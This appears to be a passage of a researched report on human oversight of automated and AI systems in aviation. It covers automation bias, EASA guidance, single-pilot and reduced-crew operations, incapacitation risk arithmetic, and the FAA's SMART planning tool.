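| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 750 years | No test alone; a controller shown to 10⁻⁶ with a monitor simple enough to be very probably free of dangerous faults |

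## Giving the human a supervisory role that works

When tests and monitors leave a gap in a safety case, an applicant may try to fill it by keeping a person "in the loop". The applicant is then making a claim about what that person will do, which needs evidence like any other claim. EASA told regulators in September 2026 that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough". It suggested that they ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

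The phrase "human in the loop" is ambiguous. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person can change what the system does, from an information loop, in which the system only keeps the person informed. A controller who watches software turn two aircraft towards each other, and has no time to stop it, is only in the information loop.

### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each action before the machine takes it, supervise the machine and intervene if something looks wrong, or stay away until called. Each arrangement works only under certain conditions.

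| Condition | Approving each action | Supervising and intervening | On call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reasons for the proposal, and data that do not come from the machine | What the machine is doing, what it will do next, and its limits | An alert with enough context for someone who has not been watching |
| Time | Enough to check the proposal before it expires | Enough to notice, diagnose and act | Enough to do all that after getting to the controls |
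| Authority | Rejecting is as easy as accepting | An override that works on every function | An override that works over a radio link |
| Skill | Can judge the proposal without help | Can do the task by hand | Can do it by hand after long periods without practice |
| Attention | Does not approve out of habit | Stays alert while nothing happens | Is awake, available and not busy with another aircraft |

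Requiring a person to approve each action can fail because the person may not have time to check every one. Suppose a tool proposes 60 instructions an hour and a controller needs 40 seconds to check each one properly. Checking would take 40 minutes of every hour, on top of radio calls and other duties. The controller will probably start accepting proposals that look normal without checking them properly, and the applicant can no longer count those approvals as checks.

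### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mostly on industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring an automated system and to judging its decisions. Even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator also has to judge a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. If it decides faster or uses more data, the operator can't repeat its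 reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without practice and a person needs time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on Turkish Airlines 1951. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

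### Experiments on monitoring and skill

Later experiments support much of this argument, though not all of it. *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001) found that experienced controllers were worse at detecting conflicts in simulated traffic when they only monitored it than when they directed it. In a 2005 study by the same researchers, an automatic aid for finding conflicts improved controllers' performance when it was reliable. But when the aid missed a conflict, controllers using it were worse at detecting that conflict than controllers who had no aid.

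An aid can still improve safety when controllers fail to catch many of the conflicts it misses. In a hypothetical example, controllers working alone miss 5% of conflicts. The aid misses 1%, and controllers who rely on it catch only half of those, so together they miss 0.5%, a tenfold improvement. But an applicant who assumed that the controllers' misses were independent of the aid's would multiply 1% by 5% and claim a combined miss rate of 0.05%, which is ten times too low. The safety case has to use the controllers' success rate on the conflicts that the aid misses, and only an experiment with controllers using the aid can measure that rate.

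*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on how automation affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Participants made route decisions for a simulated car at five levels of automation, from none to full, and then the computer adviser failed. People who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. They had taken in the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant. The effects were smaller at intermediate levels, which kept people involved in the decisions. The result fits accidents in which crews saw the right numbers and did not realise what they meant, although the task in the experiment was not flying.

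*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) reports the most useful experiment on pilots' skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew had kept more of these skills.

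Bainbridge was therefore too pessimistic about manual skill, at least for people who had once learned it thoroughly. Extra hand flying would not fix the weakness that Casner and colleagues found, because a pilot can hold a heading perfectly without knowing where it leads. The study can't show how pilots would perform if they had used AI since their first lessons and had never built the skills. In a survey published by EASA (2025), aviation professionals also worried that people would lose knowledge and abilities if AI took over their tasks, and they rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average.

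### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they are busy, which is also when a pilot or controller most wants help.

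*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a paper about education, cites work by Skitka and colleagues in which people using a very reliable but imperfect aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report and followed its wrong instructions nearly every time. These rates measure what people do when the aid is wrong, not how often errors would happen in service.

They may also overstate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found none had experts doing realistic work, and the other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of bias. Pilots and controllers are experts, but they often work under more time pressure than people in an experiment.

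Experience corrects misplaced trust only if people find out when the machine was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants learned how far to rely on an AI adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A pilot who accepts a suggested diversion and lands safely never learns whether another airport would have been safer, so simulator training has to provide that feedback.

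Interface design also affects how well people supervise an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An override that requires three menus will therefore get less use than a button beside "accept". *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, points to early evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. A crew choosing a diversion airport an hour away could work this way, but a controller with 30 seconds to separate two aircraft would not have time.

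A good system is less useful if the people supervising it trust it too little. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experienced controllers were less willing than students to use AI and expected it to affect their work less. Their reluctance may come from knowing more about what can go wrong, but it becomes a mistake if it leads them to ignore a correct warning.

UK controllers already work safely with tools that are sometimes wrong because, according to *Trustworthy AI* (2025), they know where each tool is dependable and have workarounds for the rest. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting that expertise and training controllers in an AI system's strengths and limits. This expertise is harder to gain when a tool uses machine learning. Controllers can learn that a conventional conflict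 alert gives false alarms when aircraft are turning, but a neural network's mistakes may follow no pattern that a person would recognise, and retraining can change when they occur.

### What EASA asks of the design

EASA's 2024 concept paper relies on the existing rules for cockpit design when a system only adds to what a pilot can perceive. Once the system helps with decisions, the designer must also provide explanations that let the user judge whether the system's advice or action is appropriate.

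The amount of detail in an explanation has to fit the time available, because reading it takes attention. The system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because that changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency with seconds left, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. The crew has to rely on what they learned about the system in training, and the system can give an explanation afterwards. EASA also wants the system to show a confidence level for its output and warn the user about unsafe operating conditions.

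An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, so EASA requires explanations to be valid as well as clear. Even a valid explanation may not help much. For example, a landing function could accurately show which edges and markings led it to select a strip of pavement that is actually a taxiway.

EASA sets further objectives for systems that share a task with a person. The system has to keep its own representation of the situation, support a shared understanding of it with the user, and request a cross-check where procedures require one. When something fails, the system has to identify the cause, propose a response and explain the consequences. It also has to accept the user's rejection of its proposals.

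One objective has the system supervise the user instead of the other way round. It should detect the user's poor decisions in urgent situations, possibly from stress in their voice, and then alert and help them. This could have helped the crew of Air France 447. But if the system misreads the situation, it will warn against a correct decision and use up some of the time the person has left to act. The applicant therefore has to test cases in which the person is right and the system is wrong.

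These objectives describe what a system should be able to do, but they do not set a maximum detection time or a minimum share of failures that users must catch. The legal basis is also weaker for controllers. European rules for large aeroplanes require designers to limit crew errors and help crews manage them, but EASA found in 2024 that no equivalent requirement covered the design of equipment across air traffic management.

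### Remote pilots and absent ones

In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. Less than two years later, it covered Level 3 in the proposed third issue of its concept paper. According to mefby's summary, the proposal offers two kinds of oversight for when the person is remote or absent. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

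Remote oversight protects only against failures that the system detects. If a network mistakes a taxiway for the runway with high confidence, nothing triggers a call to the human supervisor. Delegated oversight is close to runtime assurance and has the same gaps. It may be good engineering, but "human oversight" is a doubtful name for it because no human takes part.

Aircraft with remote pilots also depend on a radio link. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km up, so a signal relayed through it takes about 0.24 seconds to travel from the aircraft to the pilot, and the reply takes as long again. During that round trip of about half a second, an airliner approaching at 140 knots covers about 35 metres, not counting any delay from video processing or the pilot's reaction. The delay is a serious problem when correcting for a gust just above the runway, though it hardly matters for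 an instruction to divert. The US Air Force long dealt with the delay on its large drones by having a crew near the airfield fly take-offs and landings over a direct link.

The link can also fail. Uncrewed aircraft then follow a programmed plan, such as circling and returning to base, and controllers need to know the plan to keep other traffic clear. For an aircraft with passengers, the designer has to assume the link may fail when it is most needed. The applicant therefore can't count a remote pilot as a safeguard in any emergency the aircraft could not survive alone, unless the link is reliable enough for that emergency. Jamming could cut off many aircraft at once, and an attacker could try to take control of an aircraft through the link.

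Air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly with nobody on board making or supervising every decision, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026). Much of the saving would come from having one person supervise several aircraft, which is EASA's example of remote supervision. Suppose one person supervises ten aircraft, each needs help once every 20 hours on average, and helping takes ten minutes. While the supervisor helps one aircraft, the chance that another needs help is about 7% if the requests are independent. But a thunderstorm that closes the destination could make all ten need help at once, and the last would wait 90 minutes. The number of aircraft one person can safely supervise therefore depends on the worst event that could affect them all at once, not on the average workload.

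### A test that a regulator could run

A regulator could test the supervisor's role in a simulator by introducing rare failures, which must come without warning. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, both as they were presented in training and unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and almost uniformly, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and much more varied.

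The participants should be ordinary pilots or controllers, including people who have not practised recently, and the session should last as long as a normal duty period. Most participants would meet no failure, so that nobody could be sure one was coming. For the rest, the simulator would introduce one fault after a long quiet period, with every alarm and false reading that the fault would cause in service. Boeing left out these alarms and readings when it tested pilots' reactions to MCAS. Some faults should produce no alarm. Tests of air traffic control should include neighbouring sectors, since *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the work as done by a team whose members hand aircraft to one another.

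The regulator would then measure:

- how long the person took to notice that something was wrong;
- whether they identified the right cause, or at least chose a response that suited it;
- whether they recovered with an adequate safety margin;
- how often people in the sessions without a fault intervened unnecessarily, and whether doing so caused danger.

An average reaction time would be a poor standard for passing. If the aircraft becomes unrecoverable after 20 seconds, the average could be eight seconds and one person in ten could still respond too late, at 25 seconds.

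Researchers have already built parts of such a test. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) put student pilots through three spoofing scenarios and recorded their reaction times, coping strategies and workload. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* assigned 102 students to each of two degrees of automation in simulated air traffic control. A regulator could compare two designs in the same way. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* added malfunctions to a busy simulated sector with more than 15 aircraft, but its sessions lasted only 24 minutes, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail.

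The number of participants limits what such a test can prove. If 29 people all recover, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar people would. Raising that figure to 99% takes 299 people, all of whom must recover. Each person can be truly surprised only once, because afterwards they will expect another failure. A test of affordable size could therefore support a claim that supervisors miss at most one failure in ten, or perhaps one in 100, but is unlikely to support a claim of one in 1,000.

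Testing supervisors with planted errors on live traffic would produce more data, but Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system made to fail more often to keep them alert. Planted errors should be kept to the simulator, where supervisors can also learn from them afterwards.

### The case for removing the person

Some engineers would conclude that a person who can't help should not be there. A supervisor can misread a correct manoeuvre as a fault and turn a safe flight into an accident. Let f be the rate of fatal machine errors, s the chance that the person corrects one, and h the rate at which the person causes a fatal accident by intervening. The person makes flying safer only if

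f × s > h

A human supervisor improves safety only if they prevent more accidents than they cause. If the machine makes one fatal error in a million landings and the supervisor corrects half of them, the supervisor must cause fewer than one accident in two million landings. If the machine improves to one error in a billion, the limit falls to one in two billion. A supervisor who made landings safer can therefore make them more dangerous once the machine improves. Having a supervisor may also do harm during design, if designers leave problems for the supervisor that they would otherwise have solved.

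Pilots' organisations take the opposite position. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. Pilots have jobs at stake, but they also know the work. However, authority is only one of the conditions for useful oversight. Pilots also need time to check the machine's decisions, and a rule that makes them responsible can't provide that time when the machine decides in half a second.

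Removing the person is also hard to justify, because the inequality requires a value for f, and testing can't measure a rate as low as one in a billion. If the machine's real error rate is 1,000 times higher than its designers believe, the person they removed might have been well worth keeping. The value of s is just as uncertain for unforeseen events, because simulator tests can't include them.

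A designer could reduce h without removing the human supervisor by limiting what the supervisor can do. A remote supervisor might choose among diverting, holding and landing while a monitor blocks dangerous commands. These limits would also prevent a rescue that the designers had not imagined.

If supervisors fail the simulator test, the applicant can redesign the job and test it again, or show that the equipment meets the safety limits without relying on them. In the second case, anyone who stays on board still has access to the controls, so the applicant has to include their mistakes in the safety case.

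## Testing the claim that one pilot is as safe as two

Airlines could reduce the crew long before they removed the last pilot, either by leaving one pilot alone in cruise while the other sleeps (eMCO) or by flying with a single pilot throughout (SiPO). Both have to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights. The Dutch aerospace centre, NLR, led the fullest public study of whether they are, with its German counterpart, DLR, as a subcontractor, and concluded it for EASA in June 2025.

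Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety for eMCO "can currently not be demonstrated", partly because manufacturers had not given the team details of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot. This does not mean that eMCO is unsafe, or that nobody could make it safe enough.

### How the study compared one pilot with two

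The team worked through 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking. For each, it described what two pilots do now and asked what would replace the second one. It assumed that the autopilot stays on throughout the rest period, and that the lone pilot ends it early and wakes the other pilot if something serious happens.

Loss of cabin pressure shows how the method works. At 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The study assumes that an eMCO aircraft would start its emergency descent automatically, so the flying pilot's main task is to put on an oxygen mask. The resting pilot has to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask too, possibly within 15 seconds. The team could not say whether a person who has just woken up can do that.

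The comparison is qualitative and gives no accident rate for either kind of flight. Its baseline also seems idealized, because European guidance already allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies alone. Supporters of eMCO can fairly cite this as a precedent, but they propose rest periods of 120 to 150 minutes.

### The A320 experiment

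People think less clearly for a while after waking up, an effect called sleep inertia. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of this effect on five crews in an A320 simulator. The ten pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. Half an hour into the flight, the first officer reclined his seat and tried to sleep while the captain flew.

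Two crews completed a rest period of 150 minutes, including 20 minutes for the first officer to wake up properly, and had an engine fire 40 minutes after the rest period ended. For the other three crews, a controller reported after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. The engine fire followed three minutes later.

| Average | Rest ended as planned (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
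|---|---|---|
| First officer's sleep | 99 minutes | 38 minutes (2 pilots measured) |
| Time from waking to the fire | 62 minutes | 4 minutes (2 pilots measured) |
| Time from the fire to pressing the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Time to releasing the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Time to clearing the warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Crews with a newly woken first officer did the urgent steps almost as quickly. Clearing the warning took longer, but it isn't urgent, and one crew that needed 11 minutes accounts for most of the difference. But one of the three newly woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work. One case in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, so this experiment can't show how often that would happen.

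The test was also fairly mild. The first officers whose sleep the team could measure woke from light sleep, and the airport closure had woken them before the fire started. Sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more than speed, and the sample of crews was too small to analyse how well they chose a diversion airport.

The captains' condition may be the greater worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They couldn't have coffee or food, which they would normally use to stay alert. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so Fischer and colleagues could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a short night. One captain slowed down after the airport closure to give his colleague more time to wake up. A list of equipment failures would not include this effect.

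The team wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but after ten months of recruiting it had five. It attributed the shortfall partly to the lack of pay and the political sensitivity of eMCO among pilots. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* that the subject was so sensitive that the project, at EASA's request, had no LinkedIn account and avoided public events.

### The A350 experiment and NASA's earlier work

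The A350 experiment tested how a lone pilot copes with problems in cruise, including a passenger's medical emergency and a complex system failure. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records a plan to test about ten crews on each task. The researchers said the pilots were briefed on the scenarios beforehand, which would have reduced any surprise.

In the medical emergency, pilots who woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The system failure caused a high workload for some lone pilots, though workload varied a lot between crews. The pilots considered a working autopilot essential for completing the recovery alone, so a failure that also disconnects the autopilot would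 be much harder to handle alone.

NASA and the FAA compared crew sizes in a motion simulator with the cockpit equipment of a current airliner, and published the results in 2017. Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety and performance lower, but crews in every arrangement overcame the failures they met. These results suggest that one pilot can often manage, but a few dozen simulated failures can't show that fatal outcomes are as rare with one pilot as with two.

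### If the lone pilot collapses

Neither experiment in the EASA study simulated a pilot collapsing. The researchers would have needed an actor to play the pilot, and they chose to study other events. The most obvious hazard of eMCO therefore has to be assessed by calculation.

Simons (2025), who worked on the study, argues that sudden loss of consciousness in a lone pilot might be a catastrophic failure condition, because that pilot may be unable to wake the other pilot in time. If so, the limit on its probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation for airline pilots aged 55 to 65 "in the order of 1 x 10⁻⁶" but give no unit.

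A rate per hour is the most plausible reading. Aviation doctors use a "1% rule", under which an airline pilot may fly as part of a two-pilot crew if the risk of incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The automatic backup then has to satisfy

10⁻⁶ × P(backup fails) ≤ 10⁻⁹

The backup must therefore fail in no more than one case in 1,000. It has to detect the collapse, wake the other pilot, keep the aircraft steady and stop the unconscious pilot from disturbing the controls. If each of these four steps failed once in 1,000 cases, the backup would fail about four times as often as allowed.

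*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a much lower incapacitation rate of 0.45 per 10 million flight hours, citing an FAA study of US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998. The decimal point seems to be misplaced, because the FAA counted 39 incapacitations in roughly 86 million flight hours, or 0.45 per million. At that rate, the requirement would allow the backup to fail in about one case in 450. The printed figure would allow one in 45, which is ten times too lenient.

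The 1% rule itself can't be carried over to eMCO. It assumes that about a tenth of flight time is close enough to the ground for a collapse to be immediately dangerous, and that the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one such case in 100:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

For the rest of the flight, the rule assumes that the other pilot always copes, but in eMCO that pilot is asleep for part of this time.

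### Partial incapacitation

A pilot can also be ill, confused or half asleep and still be pressing buttons. In a survey of European pilots for the study, respondents had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, 2,000 times the figure for complete collapse. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the number is rough. It also leaves out cases that colleagues missed.

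Most of these episodes would presumably harm nobody. Let q be the fraction that would end in a fatal accident if no one intervened. To keep partial incapacitation within the same limit,

2 × 10⁻³ × q × P(backup fails) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Nobody has measured q, the share of partial incapacitations that are potentially fatal. If it is one in 100, the backup can be allowed to fail in only one case in 20,000. If it is one in 2,000, partial incapacitation is as dangerous overall as complete collapse, and the allowed failure rate returns to one in 1,000. But both risks count toward the same limit, which halves the allowed rate for each. A sensor that detected 90% of partial cases would be good enough only if fewer than one in 200,000 such cases were potentially fatal.

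Existing sensors are weakest at detecting subtle incapacitation. A colleague may notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd decision, and can ask a question. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen want an automatic system to perform about as well as a colleague, but found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. Eye trackers can measure drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them. Zon and Roelen also doubt that pilots would accept sensors attached to their bodies.

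Software could detect incapacitation by looking for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for long periods. The system could require the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do, although a confused pilot might still press it. A flight attendant could also check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but many cargo flights have no cabin crew. If incapacitation began at a random time, these checks would detect it after an average of seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a second pilot takes.

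A slow warning may be acceptable if the autopilot is flying normally and the pilot does nothing, but it is much less acceptable if a confused pilot is changing the route or shutting down a working engine. An applicant should therefore set detection times for particular kinds of behaviour and not rely on a 90-second average for all behaviour.

### Waking up, checking and going to the toilet

According to the literature the team reviewed, sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. That figure comes from laboratory studies of healthy adults, none of whom were pilots. It doesn't establish which tasks a pilot could do safely two or ten minutes after waking.

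Most pilots in the A350 experiment had difficulty keeping to a compulsory 15-minute waiting period. Zon and Roelen expect captains in particular to get involved at once in an emergency. People who have just woken up also judge their own alertness badly. An applicant therefore can't assume that pilots will observe a recovery period just because the manual requires it.

Longer rest periods give the sleeping pilot more time to recover, but the pilot may sleep more deeply and wake up groggier. They also leave the other pilot alone for longer. Crews in the A320 experiment worried that the flying pilot's fatigue could cancel out the benefit of the other's sleep.

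The second pilot's cross-checking is harder to replace than their manual work. Software can compare an altitude sent by data link with the one on the autopilot panel, because both are numbers. It can't yet judge every decision about weather, a sick passenger or an unfamiliar fault. For these, the study relies on pilots checking themselves, which it describes as prone to error. A pilot who chose an airport because of a misread weather report may well misread it again. The study gives no figure for how many errors a second pilot catches, so an applicant would have to measure that before claiming that a replacement catches as many.

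Toilet breaks are a more practical obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, which is shorter than a 150-minute rest period. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in because turbulence can arrive without warning. If the need becomes urgent, the other pilot has to wake up and take over while still groggy, so the cockpit is left with one impaired pilot even though nobody is ill and nothing has failed.

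### One pilot for the whole flight

In single-pilot operations there is no second pilot to wake. Some small jets already fly with one pilot, but authorities accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for airliners. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite FAA accident data from the 1980s in which 32 pilot incapacitations on charter and similar flights resulted in 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. On scheduled airline flights, another pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. Those small aircraft lacked modern emergency automation, so the figures are better evidence of the value of a backup than of how safe a new design would be.

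Near the ground, detection would have to be almost instantaneous, and the aircraft would have to complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft must in practice be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would then contribute mainly by making decisions in situations nobody foresaw, after hours of watching a machine that seldom needs intervention. SiPO therefore depends on an AI pilot for at least part of some flights, and that AI pilot would still have to be certified.

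A pilot on the ground could take over instead. NASA researchers have studied how ground staff might support single-pilot flights, and in some later concepts one person supervises several flights and helps one when needed. If each flight had its own ground pilot throughout, the airline would save little and communication within the crew would be harder. A ground pilot who served several flights would need time to understand the situation before helping. Both arrangements depend on a secure and reliable link to the aircraft.

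### What manufacturers and unions want

Aircraft manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise. They say eMCO would combine advanced aircraft systems with new procedures and training. Airbus's stated aims for eMCO include managing incapacitation, reducing workload, limiting errors and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims cover most of the problems the study identified, but Roelen and van Droogenbroeck could not assess the solutions because manufacturers had not explained how they would work. Manufacturers may have good commercial reasons for keeping designs secret, but a regulator would need to see the safeguards before counting them as evidence of safety.

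The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, opposes reduced crews in any phase of commercial flight. Its 2021 position paper, *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)*, argues that the industry is seeking fewer pilots and longer duty hours "at zero cost". It also points out that a second pilot reduces the risk of a fatal accident from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000, which matches the arithmetic of the 1% rule.

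The charge of commercial motive is plausible. Zon and Roelen expected eMCO to bring no economic benefit if limits on duty time stayed the same, so the savings depend on letting two pilots cover flights that now need more. Pilots' unions also have a direct interest in the number of jobs. Neither motive is evidence of whether a particular cockpit is safe. ECA's best argument, which doesn't depend on motives, is that if the new technology improves safety, manufacturers could install it in cockpits with two pilots.

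### EASA's decision and the evidence it could produce

EASA has taken much the same approach. It accepted that the study had not sufficiently demonstrated equivalent safety with current cockpits, and now focuses its rulemaking on developing and using advanced cockpit technology in two-pilot operations. It has left open whether a "Smart Cockpit" could support new kinds of operation once the technology has proved its safety benefit in normal service. Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called the published report a "change of heart", while EASA said the result was in line with expectations.

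In a reporting period that ended in August 2025, a European project listed on CORDIS was working on autonomous systems to support single-pilot flights if the pilot becomes incapacitated. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (October 2025) refers to an age limit of 60 for eMCO certification and to the need for a new way of assessing medical risk before airlines introduce eMCO. An age limit would remove some of the pilots most likely to become incapacitated, but more than half of all incapacitations can't be predicted at periodic medical examinations.

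Flights with two pilots could provide good evidence about partial incapacitation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would have about 8,000 noticed cases a year at the survey's rate. The second pilot could report cases the sensor missed, as long as airlines made it safe to report a tired colleague.

Complete collapse is too rare for this approach. To show with 95% confidence that a backup fails at most once in 1,000 cases, it would have to handle about 3,000 collapses without a failure. If each pilot collapses at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same fleet would have about eight collapses a year, and reaching 3,000 would take about 375 years. An applicant would instead need thousands of staged collapses in simulators, with actors slumping over the controls, falling silent or fighting the autopilot. It would then have to argue that real illness produces the same sensor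 readings.

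## What AI has been shown to do in air traffic control

Some control centres and towers already use AI, but mostly for tasks that support controllers rather than for control itself. The closer a system comes to directing aircraft, the more the evidence for it comes from simulation.

### Planning traffic with SMART

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three main Washington airports. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already used similar software from the company.

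SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where there will be more flights than the airspace can handle. If storms are likely to block a route at five o'clock, it might suggest sending some flights another way. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national Command Center in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace. Managers there decide whether to act. Three groups of people can therefore stop a bad recommendation before it is carried out, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

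The FAA's AI tool SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The FAA says SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, as quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that built it, told NPR that its users are traffic managers and that "this is not about automating air traffic control". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it "dumb AI", as Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. It makes predictions and doesn't generate text as a chatbot does.

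The boundary is less clear than these statements suggest. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer that gives everyone a shared view before flights depart. But at the launch, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said "we are now making those subtle trajectory changes". The same company is building a related system that, according to the FAA, arranges "highly localized flight reroutes" around severe weather. A reroute in flight can quickly change a controller's workload, and it leaves less time to reconsider than a delay at the gate.

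On the day the FAA launched SMART, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the agency to suspend it. His office's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026) says he had heard that the agency neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them to use the tool. The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

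*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. On 9 October, however, Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause. In their letter, which Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) published, they asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, how well SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether controllers can override a recommendation that local managers have accepted.

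The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they feared, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That fear fits a chatbot better than a forecasting tool like SMART, which is more likely to make an ordinary forecasting error, such as underestimating how many aircraft a storm will push into a neighbouring controller's airspace.

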